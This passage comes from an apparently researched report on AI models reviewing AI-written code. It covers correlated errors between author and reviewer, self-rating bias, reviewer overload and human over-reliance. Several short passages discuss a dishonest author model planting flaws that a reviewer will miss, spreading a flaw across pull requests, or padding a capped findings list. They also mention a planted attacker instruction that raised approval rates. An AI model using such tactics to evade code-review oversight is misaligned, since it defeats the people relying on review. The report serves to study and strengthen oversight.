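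Alexopoulos and colleagues ran the only direct test of hiding the description from the reviewer. When they removed it and other metadata, the reviewer caught the vulnerability in every case where misleading text had caused it to miss one. This is strong evidence that removing such text protects against misleading descriptions, but it doesn't show how many correct changes a reviewer would wrongly flag without an honest description.

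Shahriar and colleagues suggest hiding the description when the reviewer judges security and showing it when the reviewer checks whether the code does what its author intended, but they did not test this. A team could have the reviewer record its findings from the code before reading the description, then require it to cite evidence from the code before withdrawing any of them. The reviewer would then record the suspended-user flaw in `can_edit` before reading the claim that the login page already handles it.

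Even if the description is hidden, comments in the code can make the same claims. Removing the author's name is easy and loses little information, though a model might still recognize the author's style.

### Requirements from the task owner

In the loan example, the reviewer needs the library's original request because the author model's description only repeats the misunderstanding. A person or the harness can pass the request to the reviewer unchanged. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a system that works out the intended repair from the reported issue and the evidence the agent gathered before it sees the finished patch, then compares the two.

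None of these experiments directly compares the owner's requirements with the author's description, and Song's test of withholding requirements gave mixed results. Moon and colleagues gave their models the real task, but comments describing a different task still lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%.

Reviewers can also misread good requirements. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, examined 4,190 explanations that five models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 14% of them, the model had invented a requirement, and in 12% it had misread a real one. Asking the reviewer to quote the requirement that the code supposedly violates would make such mistakes easier to spot.

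### A demand for proof

A reviewer can explain its verdict without proving it. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o for only a yes or no, it wrongly rejected 26% of the correct programs in one benchmark. When they also asked for an explanation and a fix, it rejected 73% of the correct programs, and the share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. The longer prompt seems mostly to have lowered the threshold for rejection.

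Running the proposed fixes helped much more. Jin and Chen overturned a rejection if the original program passed the tests and the fix either changed nothing or broke something. Averaged over the five models, false alarms on the same benchmark fell from 55% to 16%, with little increase in accepted bugs. However, they used the benchmark's own tests, which correct programs pass by design, and real pull requests don't come with such tests.

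Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, had Claude Opus 4.5 decide whether two patches for the same bug would produce the same test results, without running them. In one case, a patch called `format()` to shorten a year to two digits. Django defines its own `format()` in the same file, which overrides Python's built-in function and expects a date, so the patch crashes. With an ordinary prompt, the model assumed the call was harmless. When a template required it to state its premises and trace each step through the code, the model looked up the function and found the error.

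The template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% on 170 difficult pairs of patches. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0% on pairs that behaved the same and from 78.6% to 82.9% on pairs that behaved differently. A change of threshold would have raised one and lowered the other, so the model had become better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The reviews took 2.8 times as many steps, and the model still missed differences when it failed to trace every relevant path. Ugare and Chandra did not add misleading claims, so it is unknown whether tracing also protects against those.

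*Agentic Interpretation* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a reported flaw counts only if the harness can reproduce it. This would stop a reviewer from inventing a memory problem because of the author's name. It wouldn't catch a flaw that the reviewer never looked for because the description was reassuring, so approvals need evidence too. For `can_edit`, the reviewer could be required to list the line in each of the eight callers that blocks suspended users, and it would find no such line for the phone app.

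## How far author and reviewer make the same mistakes

A reviewer that ignores every claim in a pull request can still miss a flaw because it would have made the same mistake itself. Suppose a program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of radius 6. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit, since a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) covers them all. But the author model's code computes the circle that passes through all three points, which has a radius of 13, so the program wrongly reports that they don't fit. A reviewer that also confuses this circle with the smallest one would check the formula, find nothing wrong and approve the change.

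In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked AI agents from several companies to write the same missile-launch program. The 48 programs that passed a screening test then ran on a million test cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 cases, but this happened on 429. The most common cause of these shared failures was the circle mistake, which agents from several companies made.

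Ron and colleagues were repeating a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program and found that people's failures overlap too. Shared mistakes make a second opinion less useful, but it can still help. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

### Why independence matters

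Suppose that each task gives the author one opportunity to make a particular mistake. Let a be the share of tasks where the author makes it, and b the share where the reviewer would miss it. The mistake gets through review if both happen. If the two events are independent, this happens in a share ab of tasks, which is 5% when a = 0.20 and b = 0.25.

Without independence, the two error rates only set limits. The escape rate can't exceed a, because every escape needs a mistake by the author, and it can't exceed b, because every escape needs a blind reviewer. The share of tasks where at least one of the two fails is a + b minus the escape rate, and that share can't exceed 1. Together these facts give the Fréchet limits:

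max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ escape rate ≤ min(a, b)

In the example, the escape rate can be anywhere from 0% to 20%. At 20%, every mistake the author makes gets through.

The correlation r determines where in this range the escape rate falls. For two yes-or-no events, r is the escape rate minus ab, divided by the product of the events' standard deviations, √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)). Rearranging gives

escape rate = ab + r × √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

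With r = 0.25, the second term is 0.25 × 0.173, or about 0.043, and the escape rate rises from 5% to about 9.3%.

| Correlation r | Escape rate | Share of the author's mistakes that the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.29 (lowest possible) | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 5.0% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 9.3% | 47% |
| 0.50 | 13.7% | 68% |
| 0.87 (highest possible) | 20% | 100% |

The last column shows that a benchmark can overstate how many of an author's mistakes a reviewer will catch. This reviewer would catch 75% of flaws spread evenly over all the tasks, but at r = 0.25 it catches only 53% of this author's mistakes. SecPRBench and CRBugBench probably consist mostly of human mistakes, so their catch rates are weak evidence of the correlation between a given author model's mistakes and its reviewer's.

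A low correlation doesn't make up for a large loss of skill, though. A completely independent reviewer that misses half of all flaws would let 10% escape, slightly more than the better reviewer does at r = 0.25.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and reviewer without an external specification both reason from the same code, so their joint miss rate approaches that of one model alone. That would put the escape rate at the upper Fréchet limit, which requires the two to share nearly all their mistakes. The paper argues this but does not measure it. A specification also does not fully solve the problem, since the agents that made the circle mistake had one.

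The formula also assumes that mistakes are accidental. An author that inserts flaws on purpose would choose flaws it expects the reviewer to miss. That could push the escape rate toward the upper limit even if the two models' accidental mistakes have little in common.

### Whether stronger models share more mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of 130 models to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers measured the agreement beyond what accuracy explains:

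similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

One study sorted models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. It counted two models as disagreeing when they picked different wrong answers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause remains unclear.

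*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a larger set of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key, they overstated the accuracy of weaker models because wrong answers that matched the judge's were marked correct. The effect was often largest for models from the same company as the judge.

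Models tend to make the most similar mistakes when both are strong, but here a strong model reviews a weak one's code. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and five small open-weight models judge which of two answers was better. The mean error correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, but 0.07 between a frontier model and a small one.

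On these questions, the frontier models were wrong 11% of the time on average, and the small models 34%. By the formula, those rates mean that a frontier model would be wrong on about 48% of the questions that another company's frontier model got wrong. It would be wrong on only about 14% of the questions that a small model got wrong, which is barely above its average of 11%.

The difference in error rates explains part of the contrast, because two models with error rates of 11% and 34% can't have an error correlation above about 0.49. But the correlation of 0.07 is still much lower relative to its maximum. The result supports using a reviewer more capable than the author, but the models were judging preferences, not code. The small models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, are also much weaker than an author model a team would choose today.

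Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and compared which tests their programs failed. In about 66% of pairs, the failures overlapped significantly more than expected by chance, and the overlap was greater on edge cases such as the largest allowed input. But the stronger models' failures were more distinctive than those of the weak models, which tended to fail alike. The models were older and mostly small, and none reviewed another's code, so it is still uncertain whether shared mistakes in code become more common as models improve.

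### What a different model family fixes

Many teams choose a reviewer model from another company, hoping it will make different mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this idea with 15 open-weight models from five families. Pairs of models judged the same fixed claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". They did not review each other's code or other output.

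False agreement means that both models accept a false claim, so it plays the part of an escaped defect. The family comparison used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its text. The researchers built the probes in two ways:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
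| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim (false agreement). In the formula, the correlation term makes up only about half of false agreement, so a modest drop in correlation lowers false agreement by about one percentage point, and using a slightly less accurate model can cancel that reduction. When Gorbett and colleagues removed the accuracy difference between the two groups of pairs, false agreement still fell by only 0.9 points with one probe and not at all with the other.

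Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would learn much more by testing its own author and reviewer models than by checking that different companies made them.

The same study offers a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If a model accepts the claim that 61 is less than 72 and also accepts the opposite claim, it must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. A team could try this with `can_edit` by asking each model, in separate sessions, whether the function blocks suspended users and whether it lets them through.

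However, the check can't detect a mistake that both models make consistently. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted in their text answers was false, but contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11% of it false. The models that both compute the wrong circle would probably pass the check.

### When a model rates its own work

A model that reviews its own code may miss errors for the same reason it made them, but it may also judge the code more leniently because it has just written it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) separated this second effect from the first by changing only where in the conversation the code appeared.

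The models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of passing from failing patches gives 1.

| Where the model rated its patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, with the patch supplied by the user | 0.99 |
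| In a later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| In the same turn in which it wrote the patch | 0.89 |

The model puts a failing patch ahead of a passing one in about 1 of 100 pairs at 0.99 and about 11 of 100 at 0.89. The bias mainly raised the ratings of incorrect patches, which are the ones a review needs to catch. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed an attacker's planted instruction. A larger reasoning budget did not consistently help.

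Simply telling a model that it had written the patch did not cause the bias, and the bias was weaker when a different model had written the patch. Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on a fixed set of patches will miss the problem, because the model didn't write those patches in the current conversation. The baseline score of 0.99 is far higher than reviewers achieve on real pull requests, so the drop is more informative than the absolute scores.

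A new session removes this bias without a second model. Comparing self-review in the same session with review by another model therefore overstates the benefit of the second model, because the measured improvement includes the effect of starting a new session.

A preference for a certain style can also make a model appear to favor its own code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini chose Claude's 63% of the time when judging the same pairs. Much of the difference came from Claude's preference for code with documentation. After the researchers removed such differences in style, no model showed a significant preference for its own code.

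### Two reviews by one model or by two

Song's experiment, described earlier for its comparison of fresh and continued sessions, also tested whether a different model finds different errors. It covered ten ways of reviewing the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, for a total of 900 sessions. The other reviewers were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main comparison gave each method two reviews in fresh sessions, without the original requirements:

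| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Both by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair's 14-point lead is statistically significant (p = 0.006). But in the sessions that could be compared, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.18). GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, and including it would then explain why the mixed pair did well.

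The two models' misses still overlapped. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common. They had 65, a correlation of about 0.31. This correlation is between two reviewers, so it doesn't measure whether a reviewer shares the author's mistakes. Claude had planted the errors in separate sessions, so they weren't mistakes it had made while writing.

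A weak second model didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session and 32.3% for GPT-5.4. The gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 isn't significant. Claude had the highest F1 on the ten pieces of code, at 40.7% against 37.2%, while GPT-5.4 led on the documents by 42.1% to 24.5%.

Withholding the requirements raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini Flash and 2.2 for Gemini Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Nobody tested these changes for significance, and if failed sessions count as reviews with no findings, Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points. The second review in the same session missed more errors than a single review (recall of 22.7% compared with 28.3%), and a larger share of its findings were false alarms (precision of 21.0% compared with 26.2%).

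Different models also raise false alarms of their own. About 9% of the wrong findings by the other companies' models came from gaps in their knowledge, and most of these were reports that a real feature or tool did not exist. This is a particular risk when the reviewer is older than the software the author uses.

The data have serious problems beyond the unreliable run and the incomplete records already mentioned:

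- The software that matched findings to planted errors could credit a finding for naming the right line, even if the explanation was wrong. Nobody checked its matches by hand.
- It compared words with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. It may therefore have undercounted what Claude found and exaggerated the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.
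- Claude's three runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% and Claude pairs 30.0% to 42.7%, so both headline figures are the highest in their range.
- Fourteen sessions with other models failed, and Song left them out.

Adding a third model, Gemini Pro, raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points. Larger panels show the same diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models with an average error correlation of 0.39 carried about as much information as 2.2 independent models. This figure comes from the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of models and r is their average error correlation. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

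*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026), a case study from one software team, gives a more favourable impression. It reports that 87 of the 154 confirmed issues were each found by only one model, and that adding a second company's models raised coverage from 33.6% to 57.1%. Four of the five providers reviewed only part of the work, so some of the gain comes from the second provider reading work the first never saw. The team also had no repeated reviews by one model to compare with. Its list of issues consists overwhelmingly of what the models found, so it can't show the flaws they all missed.

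### Claude and Codex as each other's reviewers

Greptile, a company that sells AI code review, tested reviewers on mistakes that the author models had made themselves. Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, collected 500 pull requests by Claude Code and 500 by Codex, with about 1,500 comments that pointed to verified bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed every pull request three times. The labels on the chart of results are unclear, but the accompanying text fits these catch rates for serious bugs:

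| Author | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Codex | 53.7% | 50.5% |

For each author, the other company's model was the better reviewer. Only GPT-5.5, however, found more bugs in the other model's code than in its own, though the article claims this of both. Opus caught 60.0% of the bugs in Claude Code's work and 53.7% of those in Codex's. Both reviewers caught a smaller share of Codex's bugs, and that difference is much larger than the gain from using the other company's model as the reviewer.

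Averaged over both authors, the catch rate was 57.9% when a different model reviewed the code and 55.3% when the same model did. Caridad gives no margin of error, and a gap of 2.6 points could be mostly noise. The list of bugs comes from comments on the pull requests, so it leaves out bugs that nobody noticed. Greptile also has a commercial interest in the result, since it built a feature that sends code to a reviewer from the other company.

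The article suggests that models introduce the same types of bugs that they overlook. Missing behaviour made up 35% of the bugs in Claude's code and 24% in Codex's, and Opus caught fewer of these bugs than GPT-5.5 did (63% against 69%). Six of the eight categories fit this pattern. However, the comparison covers only two models, and tossing a coin for each category would produce at least six matches about 14% of the time, so the claim is plausible but weakly supported.

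Some bugs that a reviewer seems to miss are ones it found but didn't report. GPT-5.5 initially had very low recall, yet its reasoning summaries named bugs that it left out of the review, including a deadlock (two operations waiting for each other forever). Asking for about 7 to 10 comments recovered much of the lost recall. Caridad suspects that OpenAI's review prompt made the model too selective. A team that switched reviewer models to fix this might credit the new model's different knowledge for the improvement, when changing the prompt would have been enough.

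### Separating capability from difference

Separating the effect of a reviewer's strength from the effect of its model family would require testing strong and weak reviewers from both the author's family and another one. All of them would have to look for mistakes the author had actually made, in fresh sessions with the same instructions. None of these experiments does this for code. In Song's experiment, the best reviewer that differed from the author may also have been the strongest, and Greptile compared two strong models but no weak ones.

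The available comparisons suggest that a reviewer's capability usually matters more than whether it is a different model from the author. Greptile estimates a gain of 2.6 points from using a different model of similar strength, while replacing GPT-5-mini with Claude Opus 5 raised the catch rate on CRBugBench by about 31 points. These figures come from different tests, and the second involves a very large capability gap, so their ratio means little. But Song's weak reviewer from another company did no better than the author's own model, and in Xiang and colleagues' programming contests, a weaker model from another company made Claude's solutions worse.

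For accidental flaws, a team should therefore choose the strongest reviewer it can afford and, among models of similar strength, prefer one from a different family than the author model. If it tests the candidates on the author model's own bugs, it should use bugs that people found or later failures revealed, because a list compiled by the candidates would leave out the bugs they all miss.

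## Reviewer fatigue and overload

Even a strong reviewer can miss a flaw because it has too much to read. People lose concentration during a long session and need breaks, and they read less carefully when the queue is long or real flaws are rare. A model doesn't tire, so its thousandth review of the day should be as good as its first. Within a single review, however, its recall can fall if the change is long, and it can stop investigating early or run out of token budget before it reaches the flaw. An overloaded model needs a smaller task, better instructions or a larger token budget.

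### Attention in human reviewers

When Fagan introduced formal code inspection, he limited meetings to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. A review-software company's 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco led to the often-repeated advice to read at most 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The median open-source change in CRBugBench, the benchmark by Yang, He and colleagues, has 189 changed lines. At 500 lines an hour, reviewing it would take about 23 minutes, and reviewing twenty such changes would take more than seven and a half hours.

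People also miss more when there is little to find. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search simulated luggage X-rays for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. The size of the effect may differ for code, but a developer reviewing changes that are nearly all sound is also searching for something rare.

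Reviewers also become less attentive across a large change. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites an experiment in which 106 people were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. In the paper's own data, 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects, each additional file lowered the odds that any one file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file with a 30% chance of a comment would have about a 15% chance if the change had ten more files.

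The link to actual bugs is weaker. Files in first position were later part of a bug fix 56.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for files in thirtieth position. This measure is crude because it counts more than half of all files as buggy. Review tools also list files alphabetically, so a file's position partly reflects what kind of file it is.

A November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, reports that 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said that pull requests had grown. Most respondents (82%) said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code, but 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its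 tests. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, benefits if people appear unable to keep up. The responses are also opinions about attention, and only 22% of respondents said that their organizations track escaped defects.

### Long changes and models that stop early

Older models had trouble with long inputs. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) found that models missed more vulnerabilities near the end of large files, even when the whole file fit in the context window, according to the literature review *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024). The review also cites a study in which accuracy fell on inputs longer than 3,000 characters. That is less than 100 lines of typical code, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

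The most dramatic recent numbers come from Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. They measured how F1 varied with diff size for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model:

| Changed lines | Test cases | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.657 |
| 10 to 50 | 10 | 0.800 |
| 50 to 150 | 34 | 0.070 |
| Over 150 | 14 | 0.043 |

Diff length probably explains little of the fall in F1 from 0.800 to 0.070. The 100 artificial bugs were all in diffs of at most 40 lines, and every diff above 50 lines came from a real pull request, so the type of bug changed along with the length. Among the few real changes over 50 lines, F1 fell only from 0.070 to 0.043 as length increased. The researchers also located the real bugs automatically from the lines that a fix changed, which may not all have been faulty. One of the three researchers works at VibeOps, whose review prompt they used.

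CRBugBench is better evidence than SWE-PRBench that longer inputs make reviewers miss bugs. In CRBugBench, reviewers were less likely to catch a bug in a larger diff, even after adjustment for the type of change and how visible the bug was. In SWE-PRBench, extra context lowered every model's score, but even the longest prompts were very short for a modern model.

Models also differ in how long they review before stopping. In CRBugBench, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's reviews ended by turn 17, and only 3.5% reached turn 50. Half of Claude Opus 5's ended by turn 35. Opus 5 also found more bugs, and Yang, He and colleagues suggest that its persistence may be part of the reason, though the two models differ in many other ways. Early stopping happens even on the first review of the day, so it isn't fatigue, though it can look similar.

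An agent that chooses which files to examine may skip one. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, warn that this choice can vary from run to run, so one review may catch a flaw that an identical review misses. Listing the files the reviewer opened in its report would at least make the omission visible.

### Experienced developers with an AI review in front of them

When a model reviews code first, its findings affect where human reviewers look. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) tested this with 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The developers reviewed small Java and Python programs with planted problems such as logic errors, duplicated code and misleading documentation.

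Each developer worked under up to three conditions. In one, they had no AI review. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written that last review themselves but told the developers that a model had produced it. Each condition had 24 reviews:

| | No AI review | Review by GPT-4 | Complete review |
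|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems already listed | None | 42% (mean) | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Listed problems that developers kept (mean) | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

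Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems, but most of them came from GPT-4. After subtracting those, the developers had added about 4.7 problems themselves, compared with 7.7 when they worked alone. They also focused on the lines GPT-4 had commented on. One planted bug that GPT-4 missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user asked for base 16.

The additional findings were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted problems an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other findings an average of 1.6. Developers who started from GPT-4's review were no more likely to find the planted problems, which were more serious. They didn't save time either. Their average times in the table are longer, but the difference is not statistically significant. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to understand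 each comment and check it against the code.

With 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. GPT-4 is also very old, and a current model would list far more of the serious problems. Developers would probably keep those findings, as they did with the complete review. The shift of attention is more likely to persist, since it depends on people's habits rather than the model's skill.

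That shift could undermine estimates of how well people and models work together. Yang, He and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Opus 5 would jointly catch 82.1% of the bugs in CRBugBench, compared with 71.9% for Opus 5 alone. They assume that people would still find the bugs they found in ordinary reviews. If the AI's findings draw reviewers away from the rest of the code, the true figure is lower. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the developer has finished reading, which keeps the two searches separate but saves no time.

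### What developers do with the findings

Outside the laboratory, most AI comments get no visible response. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the CodeRabbit study mentioned earlier, started with 332,693 comments. Developers replied to only about 9% of them, and the 36.4% acceptance rate given earlier covers only the comments that got replies. Developers discussed another 7.3% of this group with colleagues and rejected the rest. Silence is hard to interpret, because a developer who fixes the bug without replying leaves the same record as one who never read the comment.

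In 42% of rejections, the developer had made a deliberate tradeoff or preferred another style, so the comment wasn't necessarily wrong. One developer declined to add error handling because the code was only a prototype. False alarms made up 43.3% of rejections, or about 24% of all comments that drew a reply. The acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025, so it may well be higher now.

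A second study compares AI agents with people. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. But the agents made far more suggestions:

| | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
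| Adopted (approximate) | 14,600 | 14,500 |
| Not adopted (approximate) | 73,400 | 11,200 |

The agents therefore contributed about as many adopted suggestions as people did, but developers had to consider six AI suggestions for each one they adopted, compared with fewer than two from people. The AI comments were also longer, at 29.6 tokens per line of code compared with 4.1 for human comments. Some of the unadopted suggestions were still useful, because developers fixed the problem in another way. An agent reviewed agent-written code in only 928 of the conversations, so the study provides little evidence about a strong model reviewing a weak one.

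The largest study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), measured review speed across 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects as the projects moved from human review to language models and then to agents. The time to a decision fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days per 1,000 changed lines in projects that switched rapidly to agents, and from 8.5 to 6.0 in those that adopted AI gradually. It didn't change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier language models.

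Part of the gain could come from measuring speed in days per 1,000 lines, because reviews that involved agents tended to have larger changes. If a 200-line change and a 400-line change are each decided in one day, the first counts as 5 days per 1,000 lines and the second as 2.5, although both authors waited equally long.

The study measured quality by counting warning signs in the review process, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines, and found no improvement. Reviews with AI had more warning signs, mostly because of one that applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A team that runs one AI reviewer on everything triggers it automatically. Decisions were faster, but the study did not count bugs, so it doesn't show whether more flaws got through review.

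### False alarms and clean reports

Developers learn from each finding they check. Suppose a developer expects half of the findings to be correct, as firmly as if she had already checked ten and found five correct. She checks ten more, and only one is correct. Her new estimate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. Under the earlier rule for an ordinary bug, checking is worthwhile only above 33%, so she stops. She then gathers no new evidence, so the reviewer could improve without her noticing.

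Ignoring the findings is reasonable for ordinary bugs. But a possible leak of customer data is worth checking even if it is very unlikely to be real, and she will skip that warning too if it looks like all the others. The share of flaws that a team actually removes is

effective catch rate = reviewer's recall × share of its correct findings that somebody acts on

If a reviewer catches 75% of the flaws and people act on 40% of its correct findings, only 30% of the flaws are removed. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, only 13% of the flagged changes were vulnerable, and people learn to ignore flags that are usually wrong.

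A report with no findings creates the opposite temptation. The report is real evidence that the change is sound, so reading the code seems less worthwhile. In the same example, the AI reviewer missed 5 of the 20 vulnerabilities. If people working alone would catch 60% of vulnerabilities, they would miss 8. If they relied on the AI reviewer and read nothing, 5 would escape. If they used the AI reviewer but still read everything as carefully as before, and their misses were independent of the model's, only 2 would escape.

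Let R be the AI reviewer's recall, h the share of flaws that people catch without it, and k the share of its misses that people still catch once they have seen its report. Assuming that the team fixes everything the AI reports, adding it lowers the number of escaped flaws only if

(1 − R)(1 − k) < 1 − h

If people stop reading the code changes, k is zero, and the AI reviewer helps only if it catches more problems than they used to. It may do that on a small open-source project but not on a large private codebase, where models do worse.

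People do seem to read less. In the study of 1.02 million pull requests, agents often began the review with a summary of the change, and a person then answered with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the change was merged. Zhong and colleagues interpret this pattern as agents supporting the human reviewer, but people could equally be approving changes without inspecting them.

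*The End of Code Review* (2026) defends the practice, arguing that as agents catch more flaws, fewer remain for people to find, while human reading takes as much effort as before. This is plausible for small, low-risk changes. The paper also calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but in CRBugBench, Opus 5 took almost ten minutes per review on average, and its first five findings missed 28% of the known bugs.

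These estimates all concern accidental flaws. A model that hides a flaw on purpose would aim for a clean report, so the changes that people are most tempted to skip could be the ones that contain a hidden flaw.

### Remedies

Smaller changes help both people and models, up to a point. Kamalı and colleagues note that unrelated tasks in one pull request make it easier to miss an important change. But in Rahman and colleagues' data, changes of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, while very small and very large ones had higher rates. A sensible rule is to give each pull request a single purpose, but not to make it as short as possible.

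The harness can also divide a large change for the reviewer. OpenCodeReview, which Alibaba developed, uses fixed rules to choose which files to review and assigns each one a separate agent that can search the other files. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it had an F1 score of 25.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 11.6% for the same model in Claude Code, and used far fewer tokens. It also filters out doubtful findings, so the comparison doesn't show how much the division contributed. Splitting a change also lets a dishonest author spread a flaw over several pull requests that each look harmless, so somebody should review the combined change as well.

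Capping the number of findings lowers recall less than one might expect, because strong models rank their findings well. Opus 5 caught 63% of the bugs with its first three findings and 72% with its first five, averaged over both halves of CRBugBench's open-source tasks. Yang, He and colleagues also tried a comprehensive prompt, which lengthened Opus 5's list from about six findings to ten without improving the first five.

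But each of those tasks has only one known bug. If a change has four serious flaws, a cap of three hides at least one, and a dishonest author could plant obvious mistakes to fill the list. It would be safer to cap only minor findings and send the rest to the author model. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, and the best had an F1 score of 76%. That may be only slightly better than discarding every comment, which would score 72% if the F1 score refers to rejected comments and the test data had the usual 56% of them.

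Escalation reserves human attention for selected changes. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to AI tools that present every part of a change with the same confidence. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, authorization rules, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area.

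Suppose a team escalates 100 of its 1,000 changes to human reviewers, and these contain 12 of the 20 flaws. People then read a tenth as many changes, and 12% of what they read is flawed instead of 2%, which should help them stay alert. Only the AI reviewer can catch the other 8 flaws. The team should use fixed rules to choose which changes to escalate where possible, because an AI reviewer that misses a flaw is also unlikely to escalate it. The team could estimate how many flaws the rules miss by reading a random sample of the remaining changes.

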